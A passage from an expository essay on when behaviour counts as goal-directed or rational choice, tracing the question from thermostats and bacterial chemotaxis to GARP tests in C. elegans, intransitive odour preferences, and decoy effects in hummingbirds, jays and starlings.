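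In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) count behaviour as purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition. In the cases that interest them most, the remaining distance from the goal controls the behaviour. A torpedo that seeks its target works like this, because signals from the target correct its course. A clock doesn't, because although its designer had a purpose, its hands are not moving towards any final position. A snake's strike doesn't either, because it is too fast to be corrected on the way. Some feedback also involves prediction. A cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is about to be, whereas an amoeba just follows whatever attracts it.

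Feedback can also fail. A machine that steers towards a moving light may overshoot, correct too strongly and swing further off course each time. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, whose hands shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to their lips.

This account lets us describe machines and animals in the same terms, without mentioning thoughts. But it only requires that they have a goal. We can know that a torpedo corrects its course towards one ship without knowing which of two ships it would pursue, or whether adding a third would change which one it pursues.

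A household thermostat has a goal in this sense. Suppose its owner sets it to 20°C. It switches the heating on when the room falls below 19°C, switches it off above 21°C, and in between leaves the switch as it is. The gap between the two thresholds stops the heating from flicking on and off, and makes the thermostat a reflex agent with a very small memory.

The preference for 20°C over 15°C belongs to the thermostat's owner, not to the thermostat. The thermostat's rule links a temperature to the position of a switch, and only the wiring links the switch to warmth. Suppose an electrician connects the thermostat to an air conditioner by mistake. When the room falls to 15°C, the thermostat switches the air conditioner on and leaves it on as the room gets colder, whereas a person who preferred 20°C would turn it off.

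### How a bacterium climbs a gradient

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, finds food by a method that is almost as simple. *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988) describes a cell about a thousandth of a millimetre across that swims by rotating about six long filaments. When the filaments turn anticlockwise, they form a bundle that pushes the cell forward in a run, which lasts about a second on average. When they turn clockwise, they work against one another, and the cell tumbles for about a tenth of a second before setting off again in a more or less random direction.

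The cell cannot steer towards food, but its runs can vary in length. If the concentration of an attractant has been rising, the cell is less likely to tumble. Runs that happen to lead up the gradient therefore last longer, and the cell drifts towards higher concentrations. In Berg's simulations, it drifted at about 8% of its swimming speed.

The cell detects a rise in concentration by comparing concentrations over time. Comparing its front with its back would not work, because a moving cell always absorbs more molecules in front, so the concentration would seem to rise whichever way it swam. Macnab and Koshland (1972), in *The Gradient-Sensing Mechanism in Bacterial Chemotaxis*, demonstrated the comparison over time in *Salmonella*, which swims in the same way. They suddenly moved the bacteria from one uniform concentration to another, so that no direction led to more food. A drop still made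 them tumble, and a rise made their swimming more coordinated than usual.

Later experimenters measured how far back the comparison goes. They fixed *E. coli* cells to glass by a single filament, gave them brief pulses of attractant and recorded which way they rotated. The past second counts positively and the three seconds before it count negatively, with equal total weight. In simplified form:

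response = *k* × (average concentration over the past second − average over the previous three seconds)

Here *k* is a positive number, and a larger response means longer runs. If the concentration averaged 10 units and has risen to 12, the response is 2*k*. If it is steady at 5 or 500 units, the response is zero. In *E. coli*, the response returns to zero at a steady concentration because a slow chemical process adjusts the receptors. *Temporal comparisons in bacterial chemotaxis* (1986) describes mutants that lack this process. They weight concentrations from the past second much as normal cells do, but after a small, sudden change in concentration they fail to adapt for as long as 12 seconds.

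The response depends only on changes, as *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments* also notes, so it cannot serve as a utility function for places. A cell runs for longer when the attractant concentration around it has just risen from 10 to 12 than when it has stayed at 500. Berg describes an experiment in which a chemical reaction produced attractant evenly throughout a solution. Runs became longer in every direction, although no direction was better than any other.

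Sources disagree about how falling concentrations affect a bacterium's runs. *Optimal chemotactic responses* describes runs down a gradient as shorter than usual, but Berg reports that a gradual fall has no effect on them. He calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because its behaviour changes only when conditions improve. He also calls the signal that controls tumbling "happiness" and writes of the cell deciding whether to tumble. These are convenient names for steps in a mechanism, and he does not use them as evidence that the cell has preferences.

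### Where choice begins

Economics requires more of a rational agent than a useful response. The agent must have at least two options it could actually have taken, and its choice must depend on what those options are like. The ranking that results from its choices must also hold when someone adds, removes or exchanges options.

When a wide barren gap separates a rich patch of food from a poor one, bacteria gather at whichever patch they start near. If we count both patches as options, the bacteria at the poor patch chose badly, but they had no means of detecting the rich one. If we exclude the rich patch for that reason, they had only one patch to go to and made no choice between patches.

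A swimming cell could be said to choose constantly between a run and a tumble, but those are always its only two options. Its preferences can't form a cycle, which takes at least three options, and no third option ever appears that could upset their order. The only possible sign of inconsistency is that the cell sometimes runs and sometimes tumbles, which could be attributed to the change in concentration.

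Bacteria can also respond to conflicting stimuli. *Navigating contradictions in enteric chemotactic stimuli* describes *Salmonella* in mixtures of serine, which attracts it, and indole, which repels it. The population's response ranged from attraction through various compromises to repulsion, depending on the ratio of the two. *Collective responses of bacteria to a local source of conflicting effectors* recalls earlier experiments in which more *E. coli* entered a tube of repellent when the tube also contained an attractant. A graded response to one mixture is not a ranking of several, although it resembles the trade-offs that utility functions describe. To test for a ranking, experimenters would have to offer the bacteria different mixtures side by side, in various combinations.

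Biologists have done something like this with *Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould that has no neurons. Reid (2023), in *Thoughts from the forest floor*, describes it as a single cell with millions of nuclei that leaves a trail of slime as it moves. It generally avoids ground that genetically identical slime moulds have covered. It also avoids the slime of another species, *Didymium bahiense*, unless the only alternative is ground covered by its own kind. These choices fit a single ranking, with clean ground first, the other species' slime second and its own kind's slime last. The ranking doesn't always hold, because a strong scent of food can override the avoidance.

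Other feats of the slime mould are less relevant. It can find the shortest path to food in the middle of a maze, but Reid points out that in one experiment the scent spread along the channels and the organism only had to follow it. This took no more comparison of options than a bacterium makes when it climbs a gradient.

The slime mould is not always consistent either. *Decision-making without a brain* reports that it solved a two-armed bandit problem, in which it explored two strips with different amounts of food and had to settle on one. But the paper also cites work by Tanya Latty and Madeleine Beekman that found slime moulds are prone to the same economically irrational decisions as humans, starlings and honeybees.

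Researchers disagree about how widely to apply words like "choice" and "decision". *Decision Making in Plants* argues that brainless organisms make decisions when they combine information from inside and outside themselves to respond adaptively, even if they can't move around. Severs and Wang (2025), in *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, note that scientists often define a decision as selecting an action from several alternatives. They warn that a definition loose enough to include nearly any adaptive response, even a reflex, would explain little, while a strict one modelled on human deliberation could make researchers overlook real decisions in other organisms. They propose a definition between these, in which decisions depend on how an organism regulates itself and on its history.

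*E. coli* might qualify on that view, since it adjusts its behaviour according to the last four seconds of its history. A more practical criterion for the economic concept is whether an experimenter can change the menu of options and see which one the organism takes. The slime mould meets this criterion without a nervous system, and a machine would too.

### Flexibility without consistency, and the reverse

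A very simple machine can make choices that fit a ranking. Suppose a mechanical arm sweeps along a canteen counter from the left and pushes the first dish it hits onto a tray. It senses nothing and makes the same movement every time. If the cooks always set out soup on the left, salad in the middle and pie on the right, the arm takes soup whenever there is soup, and salad when there is only salad and pie. Its choices fit a ranking of soup first, salad second and pie third. If the cooks start putting the dishes out in a different order each day, the same arm, moving as before, may take soup rather than salad on Monday and salad rather than soup on Tuesday. No ranking without ties fits both choices.

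The arm's choices can therefore be consistent or inconsistent although it is completely inflexible. Flexible choosers can also be either:

| | Choices fit one ranking | Choices do not fit one ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible | A shopper who responds to prices and obeys GARP | The diner who weighs price, taste and speed, and whose preferences form a cycle |
| Inflexible | The arm, when the dishes always stand in the same order | The same arm, when the order varies |

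The thermostat and the bacterium belong in the top row, but they cannot be assigned to either column until someone specifies a set of menus for them.

Even the arm's place in the table depends on how we describe its options. If they are "the leftmost dish", "the next dish along" and so on, the arm always takes the leftmost, so it is consistent however the cooks arrange the counter. The thermostat's column also depends on the description. If its options are "on" and "off", it picks "on" in a cold room and "off" in a warm one, even though the options are the same. If they are "bring the room closer to 20°C" and "take it further away", a correctly wired thermostat picks the first in both rooms.

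### Functions that fit everything

We can also make the arm consistent by calling it indifferent between all the dishes, since a constant utility function fits any record of choices. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that anything counts as an agent if we allow such a function. Calling the arm indifferent leads to no false predictions only because it doesn't predict which dish the arm will choose.

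A utility function that varies can be just as empty. Suppose the options are whole histories, each a complete record of what happens over some period, and the function gives 1 to the history that actually occurred and 0 to all the others. Whatever a thing did, it maximised this function. A stone on a beach maximises a function that gives 1 to lying still. We could also write a function for the thermostat that gives 1 to every history in which it follows its rule and 0 to the rest. This function predicts what the thermostat will do next, but we could already predict that from the rule.

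Hodgson (2012), in *On the Limits of Rational Choice Theory*, makes a similar complaint about economics. An economist can remove any cycle of preferences by splitting one of the options into two, as with the diner's pie, or by making utility depend on circumstances as well as consumption. Utility is then U = f(X, E), where X is everything the person consumes and E is the circumstances. Since the circumstances are never exactly the same twice, no two choices can conflict, even if f never changes. For example, someone who orders steak one day and fish the next may have seen a report about mad cow disease in between.

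Hodgson regards this generality as a weakness. He cites the economist Gordon Tullock, who claimed that organisms from bacteria to bears can be treated as having the same general kind of utility function as people in economics textbooks. Hodgson thinks a theory that covers so much explains little about people in particular.

Evidence can refute the claim that people maximise money. Some people choose $10 for certain over a 2% chance of $1,000, although the gamble is worth $20 on average. They are not maximising their expected winnings, but they may still be maximising utility if they dislike risk.

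Hodgson's conclusion that no evidence could ever refute utility maximisation is correct if economists may use any function and redescribe the options at will, but they don't usually allow themselves so much freedom. In the experiment with three securities, most participants broke GARP, so no utility function that rises with money in every security fits their choices. An economist could reconcile those choices with utility maximisation only by supposing that the participants sometimes wanted less money, or that something relevant changed between one budget and the next. Hodgson could reply that the experiment refuted the added assumptions rather than utility maximisation itself. That seems fair, but it also means economists can make testable claims if they state those assumptions.

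### Fixing the options and the functions in advance

The remedy is to decide what the options are, and what utility may depend on, before looking at the choices. For the mechanical arm, an experimenter might allow utility to depend on the dish and any money beside it, but not on where the dish stands, and require that more money is always better. She then puts a plain bowl of soup on the left and an identical bowl with a coin beside it on the right. The arm takes the plain soup. No utility function she has allowed fits this choice, even by treating the options as equally good, because they all rank the bowl with the coin higher.

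Jørgensen and colleagues also exclude some trivial cases. They call an agent non-trivial only if it uses different rules for turning what it senses into action in at least two situations. Something that always lies still does not qualify. The thermostat doesn't either, because although its switch goes on and off, its rule stays the same when an electrician replaces the heater with an air conditioner. The condition still allows constant utility functions, because something whose rule changed for no reason would meet it and would still maximise a constant function.

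When they apply their theory, Jørgensen and colleagues therefore choose a form for the utility function first. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, in which each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens benefit from their own country's pollution up to a point and suffer from the world's total. The question was whether a whole country behaves like a single agent of the same kind, with the utility function

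U = *Aq* − *Bq*² − *DQ*²

where *q* is the country's own pollution, *Q* is the world total, and *A*, *B* and *D* are numbers that describe the country. They changed the citizens' preferences many times and trained a neural network to work out how each change affected the country's utility function. Then they compared the pollution that this model predicted with the pollution that the citizens' votes produced.

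The result depended on the voting system. When each country adopted the median vote, the model's errors were 89% smaller than those of a baseline that ignored the changes in preferences, and they were 95% smaller under a system that charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. When a citizen picked at random decided for the whole country, the errors were 9% larger than the baseline's. Random decisions are hard to predict with any model, so this last result may be due as much to chance as to the lack of a stable national preference. Still, the model succeeded in the other two cases, where it could also have failed.

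In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) restrict the functions differently, giving special weight to those that reward only a small share of the possible states.

An experimenter could treat bacteria in the same way. She might offer them several food sources, let utility depend only on the concentration at each source, and count the cells that gather at each. The cells might well fail this test, because their runs lengthen when the concentration rises quickly. A steep gradient toward a poor source could therefore attract more of them than a gentle gradient toward a rich one. She could then reverse their apparent preference by changing the gradients without changing the food at either source.

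## A worm with 302 neurons: passing one test of consistency and failing another

*Caenorhabditis elegans* is a roundworm about a millimetre long that eats bacteria and has 302 neurons. Katzen and colleagues gave these worms a version of the GARP test that economists give to shoppers, and the worms passed. In another laboratory, worms of the same species preferred one smell to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first.

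### Paying in swallows

The two goods were bacteria, *Comamonas* and *Bacillus simplex*. Worms grow somewhat faster on *Comamonas* (0.50 per day, compared with 0.43), so it is the better food. A worm swallows by contracting its throat, and Katzen and colleagues treated each contraction as a unit of money. In a thinner suspension, each contraction brings in fewer bacteria, so the same meal takes more contractions. The price of a food is therefore 1 divided by its density.

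| | Shopper | Worm |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Apples and oranges | Two kinds of bacteria |
| Money | Dollars | Throat contractions |
| Price | Dollars per fruit | Contractions per unit of bacteria |
| Budget | What she has to spend | All the contractions it makes in 12 minutes |

A vacuum clamp held each worm by its middle at the boundary between two streams of food, leaving its head free to swing from one to the other, much as it does in crawling. Electrodes picked up every contraction, and a camera recorded which stream the mouth was in. Each recording lasted twelve minutes, short enough to limit the risk that the worm would fill up and change its preferences.

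Some worms made many more contractions than others, so the experimenters compared the share of each worm's contractions made in each food. Suppose a worm makes 60% of its contractions in the better food, at density 1, and 40% in the poorer food, at density 2. Per contraction, it eats an average of 0.6 units of the better food and 0.8 of the poorer. It could have eaten 1 unit of the better food alone or 2 of the poorer alone, which are the two ends of its budget line.

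Seven pairs of densities gave seven budget lines, and each of the 203 worms faced only one pair. About half of the worms had spent the previous day on a plate with patches of both foods.

### No contradictions in the averages

When the foods were equally dense, the worms made more than half of their contractions in the better one, and those with a day's experience of both foods favoured it more strongly. As the better food became thinner relative to the other, its share of contractions fell, until the worms made most of their contractions in the poorer food.

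Katzen and colleagues then tested whether the average bundles on each budget line violated GARP. They found no violations in either the experienced or the inexperienced worms. To check that sampling error had not hidden one, they simulated 100 million sets of averages with the same margins of error, and none contained a violation.

By Afriat's theorem, some utility function must fit choices that satisfy GARP. The averages also fitted a particular one that economists often use for human consumers:

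U = (*βh*^*ρ* + (1 − *β*)*m*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *h* and *m* are the amounts of the better and the poorer food, *β* is the weight on the better food, and *ρ* describes how easily one food replaces the other. If *ρ* is 1, utility is a weighted sum, and the best choice is usually to spend everything on one food. If *ρ* is lower, a mixture is worth more. For example, when *β* and *ρ* are both one half, 4 units of each food give a utility of 4, but 8 units of one food alone give a utility of 2. The worms ate mixtures, and their choices fitted values of *ρ* below 1. Experience of both foods raised *β* and *ρ*. This fit is more informative than passing the consistency test alone, because two adjustable numbers describe seven averages.

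### How hard was the test?

The seven budget lines were a weak test. Katzen and colleagues calculated that a chooser picking a random point on each line would pass with probability 0.87. This makes the test about as lenient as the one using two weeks of fruit shopping.

They therefore turned to the eleven budgets that Harbaugh and colleagues had given to schoolchildren, on which a random chooser would pass the consistency test only 6% of the time. The experimenters fitted a smooth curve to the seven averages, showing how the share of contractions in the better food rose with its relative density. They then used the curve to predict what worms would choose on the eleven budgets, which the worms never actually faced. The predicted choices contained no violations, and with random error added, they still passed at least 98% of the time.

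The prediction assumes that the worms' choices depend only on the ratio of the two food densities, so it would be misleading if worms behaved differently when both foods were at low density. It also assumes a random error equal to the uncertainty in a group's average, which is much smaller than the variation between individual worms. The 98% figure therefore applies to group averages, and a single worm taken through all eleven budgets might do much worse.

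A group's average choices can be consistent even when some of its members' choices are not. The fruit shopper described earlier broke GARP by buying 2 apples and 3 oranges in the first week, when apples were cheap, and 3 apples and 2 oranges in the second, when oranges were cheap. If another shopper buys 6 apples and 1 orange in the first week and 1 apple and 6 oranges in the second, their average purchases are 4 apples and 2 oranges, then 2 apples and 4 oranges. These averages satisfy GARP, even though the first shopper's purchases do not.

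Averaging also makes random choosers look more consistent. If every worm picked its share at random, the average share in a large group would be close to one half on every budget line, and a constant share of one half never violates GARP. So 0.06 is the right benchmark for one random worm on eleven lines, but it is too low for the averages of many random worms. The worms' shares changed strongly and steadily with price, which is better evidence that they were not choosing at random.

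Testing individual worms would require giving each one several budgets, and its behaviour may change during the tests. Haley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accept-reject decision-making revealed via a quantitative and ethological study of C. elegans*, followed individual worms among small, thin patches of bacteria and found that the worms initially rejected several patches.

Referees raised other doubts, which the journal published with the paper by Katzen and colleagues. One objected that a person in a GARP experiment picks a bundle in a single decision, while a worm makes many small choices over 12 minutes. Katzen and colleagues replied that Samuelson's original theory concerned purchases per unit of time, and that a shopper also fills a trolley one item at a time. That seems a good answer, since GARP applies to the final bundle, however many steps it took to choose it.

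Another referee suggested that the better food might just give off more of a single attractive smell, and that the worms turned towards whichever stream smelled stronger rather than trading off two goods. Katzen and colleagues replied with a chemical analysis, which found different blends of compounds in the two foods and more of the known attractants in the poorer one. They also pointed out that worms swallowed the food they were raised on at the same rate, whichever it was, but swallowed the other more slowly, which suggests that they can tell the two apart. The referee supported publication but still thought the simpler explanation possible. Passing GARP does not rule it out, because worms that followed a single smell would pass too.

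### A rule that guarantees consistency

Such worms would pass because a simple rule guarantees consistent choices between two goods. Katzen and colleagues prove that a chooser who never spends a smaller share of its budget on a good when that good becomes relatively cheaper cannot violate GARP. The fruit shopper broke this rule by spending a quarter of her budget on apples when they were cheap and three quarters when they were expensive.

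The proof is geometric but can also be written in algebra. Take two budgets, A and B, whose lines cross. Suppose that B, spent entirely on the better food, would buy *x* times as much as A would, and spent entirely on the poorer food, *y* times as much, with *x* above 1 and *y* below 1. The better food is then relatively cheaper in B. Let *a* and *b* be the shares of A and B that the chooser spends on the better food.

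1. At A's prices, the bundle bought with B costs *bx* + (1 − *b*)*y* of A's budget. A could have paid for it only if this is at most 1, which means that *b* is at most (1 − *y*)/(*x* − *y*).
2. By the same reasoning, B could have paid for A's bundle only if *a* is at least *x*(1 − *y*)/(*x* − *y*).
3. A contradiction requires both. The limit in step 2 is *x* times the limit in step 1, and *x* is above 1, so *a* must be larger than *b*. The chooser must have spent a larger share on the better food when it was dearer.

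For the fruit shopper, with apples as the better food, *x* is 2 and *y* is ½. The limits are one third and two thirds, and her shares of a quarter and three quarters fall outside them. With only two goods, any longer chain that breaks GARP must include two choices that directly contradict each other, so ruling out such pairs is enough to satisfy GARP. The example with apples, oranges and pears showed that this is not enough with three goods.

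The proof implies that the true bound is far below the "new lower bound on the computational requirements for utility maximization" that Katzen and colleagues say their result sets. A pendulum that swung evenly between the two streams and drew in liquid at a steady rate would spend half its budget on each food whatever the prices. It would pass GARP on any number of budget lines, and its choices would maximise the product of the two amounts, even though it has no neurons and senses nothing. A system can therefore choose between two goods as if maximising utility without any machinery for comparing options.

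The worm does more than the pendulum, because the share it spends on each food responds to quality and price, but it may not need a much more complex mechanism. The worms swallowed at nearly the same rate in both foods, so their choices depended on how long the head stayed in each stream, and the head leaned towards the preferred side. Katzen and colleagues propose that some sensory neurons cut a head bend short when the smell of food weakens, while others extend it when the smell strengthens. As long as the combined effect grows with the relative density of a food, the worm spends a larger share on that food as it gets cheaper, and its choices satisfy GARP.

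The proposed mechanism does not calculate utility. The experimenters recorded one of the two sensory neurons called AWC while switching between better and poorer food every two seconds. The neuron became more active at each switch to the poorer food. But across the seven pairs of densities, its activity did not track the utility of the worm's choice, the worm's preference, or any of 18 other economic quantities. Other neurons might track one of these, but the mechanism does not require them to.

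### What is the worm maximising?

The utility function describes the worms' choices without identifying a goal, but Katzen and colleagues could rule out the obvious candidates. A worm trying to eat as much of the better food as possible would have stayed in that stream, and one trying to eat as much food as possible would have stayed in the denser stream. A worm trying to grow fast would have done almost the same as the second, because the foods differ so little in quality that the denser stream was better for growth whenever the densities differed. The worms instead ate some of both foods, so they were probably not maximising their fitness, at least through the food they ate.

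The worms might benefit from a mixed diet, if each food contains something the other lacks, or they might be sampling the second stream in case it improves. A worm may also be unable to turn its head back at once when the smell changes, so that some of its contractions end up in the wrong stream. In that case, the function that fits its choices partly describes the mechanics of its neck.

A referee worried that the paper's claim about rationality would mislead readers, so Katzen and colleagues added a passage saying that consistent choice neither requires reasoning nor shows that any took place.

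*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, a later paper from the same laboratory, examines how worms weigh effort against food. In this study, published in December 2025, Millet, Faumont and colleagues used an antibiotic to make *Comamonas* grow into long filaments. Worms contracted their throats as often in this food as in the normal kind but stored less fat, which suggests that each contraction brought in less. Offered both at the same density, they preferred the normal bacteria, but a high enough density of filaments reversed the preference. From these results, the experimenters could predict other pairs of densities between which worms would be indifferent. The likely mechanism is again simple, since worms left patches of the filaments more often. The study adds to the evidence that worms trade effort against food, but it does not repeat the GARP test.

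### A cycle among three smells

Iwanir, Ruach and colleagues (2019), in *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, tested whether worms' preferences are transitive. They placed 100 to 200 worms in the middle of a dish, with one attractant in two opposite quarters and another in the other two. A poison placed with each attractant paralysed the worms as they arrived, so a count showed how many had gone to each one. The 28 options were five odours and two salts at various strengths, plus a plain buffer solution. Testing every option against every other took 378 comparisons and 5,670 dishes.

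Most of the results fitted a ranking. In more than 85% of comparisons, the worms preferred the option that had attracted them more strongly when tested against plain buffer. The 28 options can form 3,276 sets of three, but the data were good enough to classify only 351 with statistical confidence. Of those sets, 243 combined three different substances, and about 3% of the 243 formed a full cycle. That percentage depends on which substances and strengths the experimenters included, so it is not a general rate of inconsistency for worms.

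After adjusting the doses, Iwanir and colleagues found a cycle that appeared reliably. The worms preferred trimethylthiazole (TT) to isoamyl alcohol and isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, but diacetyl to TT. No utility function can represent these preferences.

A group can produce a cycle even if every member has a consistent ranking. Suppose one worm ranks the odours TT, isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl, a second ranks them isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl, TT, and a third ranks them diacetyl, TT, isoamyl alcohol. Two of the three then prefer TT to isoamyl alcohol, two prefer isoamyl alcohol to diacetyl, and two prefer diacetyl to TT, which is the cycle found in the experiment. To test this explanation, Iwanir and colleagues took the few worms that had chosen TT over diacetyl and offered them the choice again. Worms with a fixed preference for TT should have chosen it again, but most went to diacetyl. The worms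 were also genetically identical and had grown up in the same conditions, which makes fixed differences in taste less likely.

### One smell changes the response to another

This seems to happen because diacetyl weakens the worms' attraction to TT. When the experimenters filled the air of the dish with a little diacetyl, fewer worms went to TT. With a moderate amount, TT repelled them. Filling the air with TT left their attraction to diacetyl unchanged. The pairwise choices would follow a ranking if each odour had a fixed attractiveness, but TT loses much of its attraction when it is paired with diacetyl.

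Iwanir and colleagues traced the effect mainly to a single pair of sensory neurons, called AWA, which respond to both odours. Three results support this explanation:

- The AWA neurons responded less to TT when diacetyl was present.
- In mutants whose AWA neurons did not work, TT was repellent even without diacetyl. This suggests that other neurons always produce a weak repulsion, which AWA normally outweighs.
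- Mutants without the receptor that AWA neurons use to detect diacetyl were still attracted to TT, and diacetyl in the air no longer turned the attraction into repulsion.

TT in turn weakens the attraction of isoamyl alcohol, and the experimenters used this to design a test of irrelevant alternatives. When worms could choose between isoamyl alcohol, diacetyl and plain buffer, about twice as many went to isoamyl alcohol as to diacetyl. When TT replaced the buffer, about twice as many went to diacetyl as to isoamyl alcohol, although only about 10% chose TT itself. Adding TT to a choice between the other two also worked like adding the decoy camera, raising diacetyl's share to more than half, which violates regularity.

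Another group, Cohen, Teichman and colleagues, tested whether a third odour changed worms' choices between two others (*Bounded rationality in C. elegans is explained by circuit-specific normalization*, 2019). They too found that the choices were rational in most cases, with exceptions that depended on which neurons the odours activated.

### Why the two results are compatible

Katzen and colleagues point out that choices between pairs of items give no information about amounts, so they cannot show whether an animal prefers more of a good to less. GARP is more demanding in that respect. But their experiment had only two foods, so it could not test for a cycle of preferences among three foods or for the effect of adding a third option. The two studies tested different kinds of consistency, and a worm can have one without the other.

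The difference in menus may also explain the results. In the chip, the worm could smell both foods on every budget, so if one smell altered the response to the other, it did so every time. GARP would still hold as long as the worms spent more on a food when it became cheaper. In the dishes, the rival smell changed from one comparison to the next, so TT was more attractive in some dishes than in others. Interference between smells could therefore cause a cycle in the dishes but no violation in the chip.

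An economist could remove the cycle by treating "TT near diacetyl" and "TT near isoamyl alcohol" as different options, as we did with the steak from a good or a doubtful kitchen. The man in the restaurant learned something about the cook from the snails, and a worm might likewise learn something about TT from diacetyl, if the two smells together come from a worse bacterium than TT alone. But Iwanir and colleagues did not test this, and they note that the concentrations they used may not be typical of the worm's natural surroundings. Their evidence shows how two smells interact in the worm's neurons, but not whether the interaction helps the worm find food.

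## Hummingbirds and starlings: when inconsistent choice reflects a change of state

The worms' preference between two smells changed when the experimenters added a third. Birds show similar reversals when they choose food, but a bird may be hungrier at one choice than at the next. A reversal could then reflect a change in the bird's state rather than a fault in its ranking at either moment.

### A third flower

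Rufous hummingbirds tend to avoid uncertainty about nectar. Cognition in the Wild's *Risk Sensitivity* (2015), from a research group at St Andrews, describes a test with artificial flowers, small wells marked with coloured paper. Every green flower holds a 30% sugar solution, while half the blue ones hold 50% and half hold 10%. Both colours average 30%, but the birds prefer green.

Hurly and Oseen (1999), in *Context-dependent, risk-sensitive foraging preferences in wild rufous hummingbirds*, offered hummingbirds three kinds of flower. Each kind held 30 microlitres on average, but one always held exactly that amount, another varied a little, and the third varied a lot. When offered two kinds at a time, the birds preferred the constant flower to either variable one. When offered all three, they preferred the slightly variable flower to the constant one, and the constant one to the highly variable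 one.

Adding the flower the birds liked least reversed their preference between the other two, which breaks the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The result also seems to break regularity. *Irrational choices in hummingbird foraging behaviour* (Bateson, Healy and Hurly, 2002) reports that only four birds faced both two and three kinds of flower, but all four chose the slightly variable flower more often when there were three. A third kind of flower should draw some visits away from the others, so a rise in all four birds is hard to put down to luck.

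Bateson and colleagues then tried a decoy of the kind that works on people. They used 16 wild male hummingbirds in the Rocky Mountains and three kinds of flower:

| Flower | Volume (microlitres) | Sugar | Energy gained (joules per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet | 15 | 40% | 81.9 |
| Full | 45 | 30% | 92.0 |
| Decoy | 10 | 35% | 59.5 |

The decoy is worse than the sweet flower on both counts, but it has more sugar than the full flower. If hummingbirds responded as people did to the decoy camera, adding the decoy flower would make the sweet flower more popular. Each bird made at least 150 choices of sweet and full flowers with the decoy present and another 150 without it. Bateson and colleagues analysed the last 100 choices in each condition.

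The decoy had the opposite effect. The birds as a group already preferred the full flower to the sweet one, and they preferred it more strongly with the decoy present. Seven of the 16 birds broke regularity, six of them by visiting the full flower more often. But the order of preference was the same in both conditions, with full first, sweet second and the decoy last. A single ranking therefore fits the group's choices, although the strength of its preferences changed.

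### Raisins in a tunnel

Another experiment that Bateson and colleagues cite found inconsistent choices even when animals chose between only two options at a time. Thomas Waite tested 12 wild grey jays in Ontario in late autumn, when they store food for the winter. A jay sat on a perch facing two wire tunnels and hopped into one of them to collect raisins. Going further in presumably felt more dangerous, because the bird would take longer to escape. The options were one raisin 28 cm inside, two at 42 cm, and three at 56 cm. Each jay chose 50 times between each pair of options.

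| Choice | Average share taking the nearer food | Range across the 12 jays |
|---|---|---|
| One raisin or two | 71% | 56–86% |
| Two raisins or three | 82% | 72–100% |
| One raisin or three | 48% | 32–60% |

Every jay took one raisin over two, and two over three, more than half the time. If their preferences were consistent, they should also have preferred one raisin to three. Under Luce's model, which gives each option a fixed value, a bird whose choices matched the averages in the first two rows would take the single raisin over the three about 92% of the time. The jays did so 48% of the time, and no individual showed a significant preference for the single raisin. Three jays significantly preferred the three raisins, which would complete a cycle, but this result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests.

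A simple rule could produce this pattern. Suppose a jay stays near the entrance unless the food further in is much better. One extra raisin is not enough to tempt it, but two extra raisins sometimes are. Like the diner who compares dishes on price, taste and speed, the jay has an orderly method that no ranking fits. (Some biologists have also built models in which natural selection favours such choices.)

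In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays*, Shafir, Waite and Smith found that both species also changed their relative preference between two options when a third was added.

### Lamb, ice cream and coffee

Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik (2004), in *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, doubt that such results show irrationality. They imagine a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee just after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later. Her choices form a cycle, but nobody would call her irrational, because she was hungry when she made the first choice and full when she made the others. Consistency requires a single ranking only while the chooser's state stays the same.

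Experimenters can usually ignore this problem with people, because they can describe the options in words. An animal has to learn what each option offers by trying it, often hundreds of times. In a foraging experiment that means eating, and different menus provide different amounts of food, so the menu may have changed the animal's state by the time the experimenters test its preferences.

Schuck-Paim and colleagues apply this to the hummingbirds and the decoy. The decoy provided the least energy, and the birds made about a fifth of their visits to it. Suppose a bird had been making 60% of its visits to full flowers and 40% to sweet ones. Using the energy rates in the table, its average is about 88 joules per second. If a fifth of its visits go to decoys and the rest divide as before, the average falls to about 82. The bird may therefore have been hungrier when the decoy was present, which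 could explain why it favoured the richer flower more strongly. This assumes that it did not make up the difference by feeding more often, which was possible because the hummingbirds came to the flowers about every ten minutes all day. Schuck-Paim and colleagues recommend checking the intervals between visits.

Their argument is harder to apply to the flowers in Hurly and Oseen's experiment. Hunger does affect how hummingbirds respond to variable nectar, since Cognition in the Wild reports that they avoid it more when rewards are poor. But all three kinds of flower held the same average volume of nectar, so adding the third should not have left the birds hungrier. Variation in how much they drank from visit to visit might have affected them in some other way, but nobody has shown that it did.

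### Starlings and their decoys

Schuck-Paim and colleagues tested their explanation on starlings. The birds pecked coloured keys, each of which delivered a fixed amount of food after a fixed delay. The next trial began a minute later.

| Key | Food (units) | Delay (seconds) | Food per second of delay | Food per minute, including the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 4.3 |
| Quick | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
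| Slow decoy | 5 | 20 | 0.25 | 3.8 |
| Small decoy | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.9 |

The large and quick keys were the focal options, whose relative popularity the experimenters wanted to measure. Both gave the same amount of food per second of delay, a ratio that predicts starlings' preferences well. The slow decoy gave as much food as the large key but took twice as long, and the small decoy took as long as the quick key but gave half the food, so each decoy gave half as much food per second as the focal options. Theories of decoy effects in people therefore predict that the slow decoy will make the large key more attractive and that the small decoy will do the same for the quick key.

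The slow decoy also supplied four times as much food as the small one, with the minute's wait included. Schuck-Paim and colleagues designed their experiments to separate the effect of this difference from any effect of comparing the keys.

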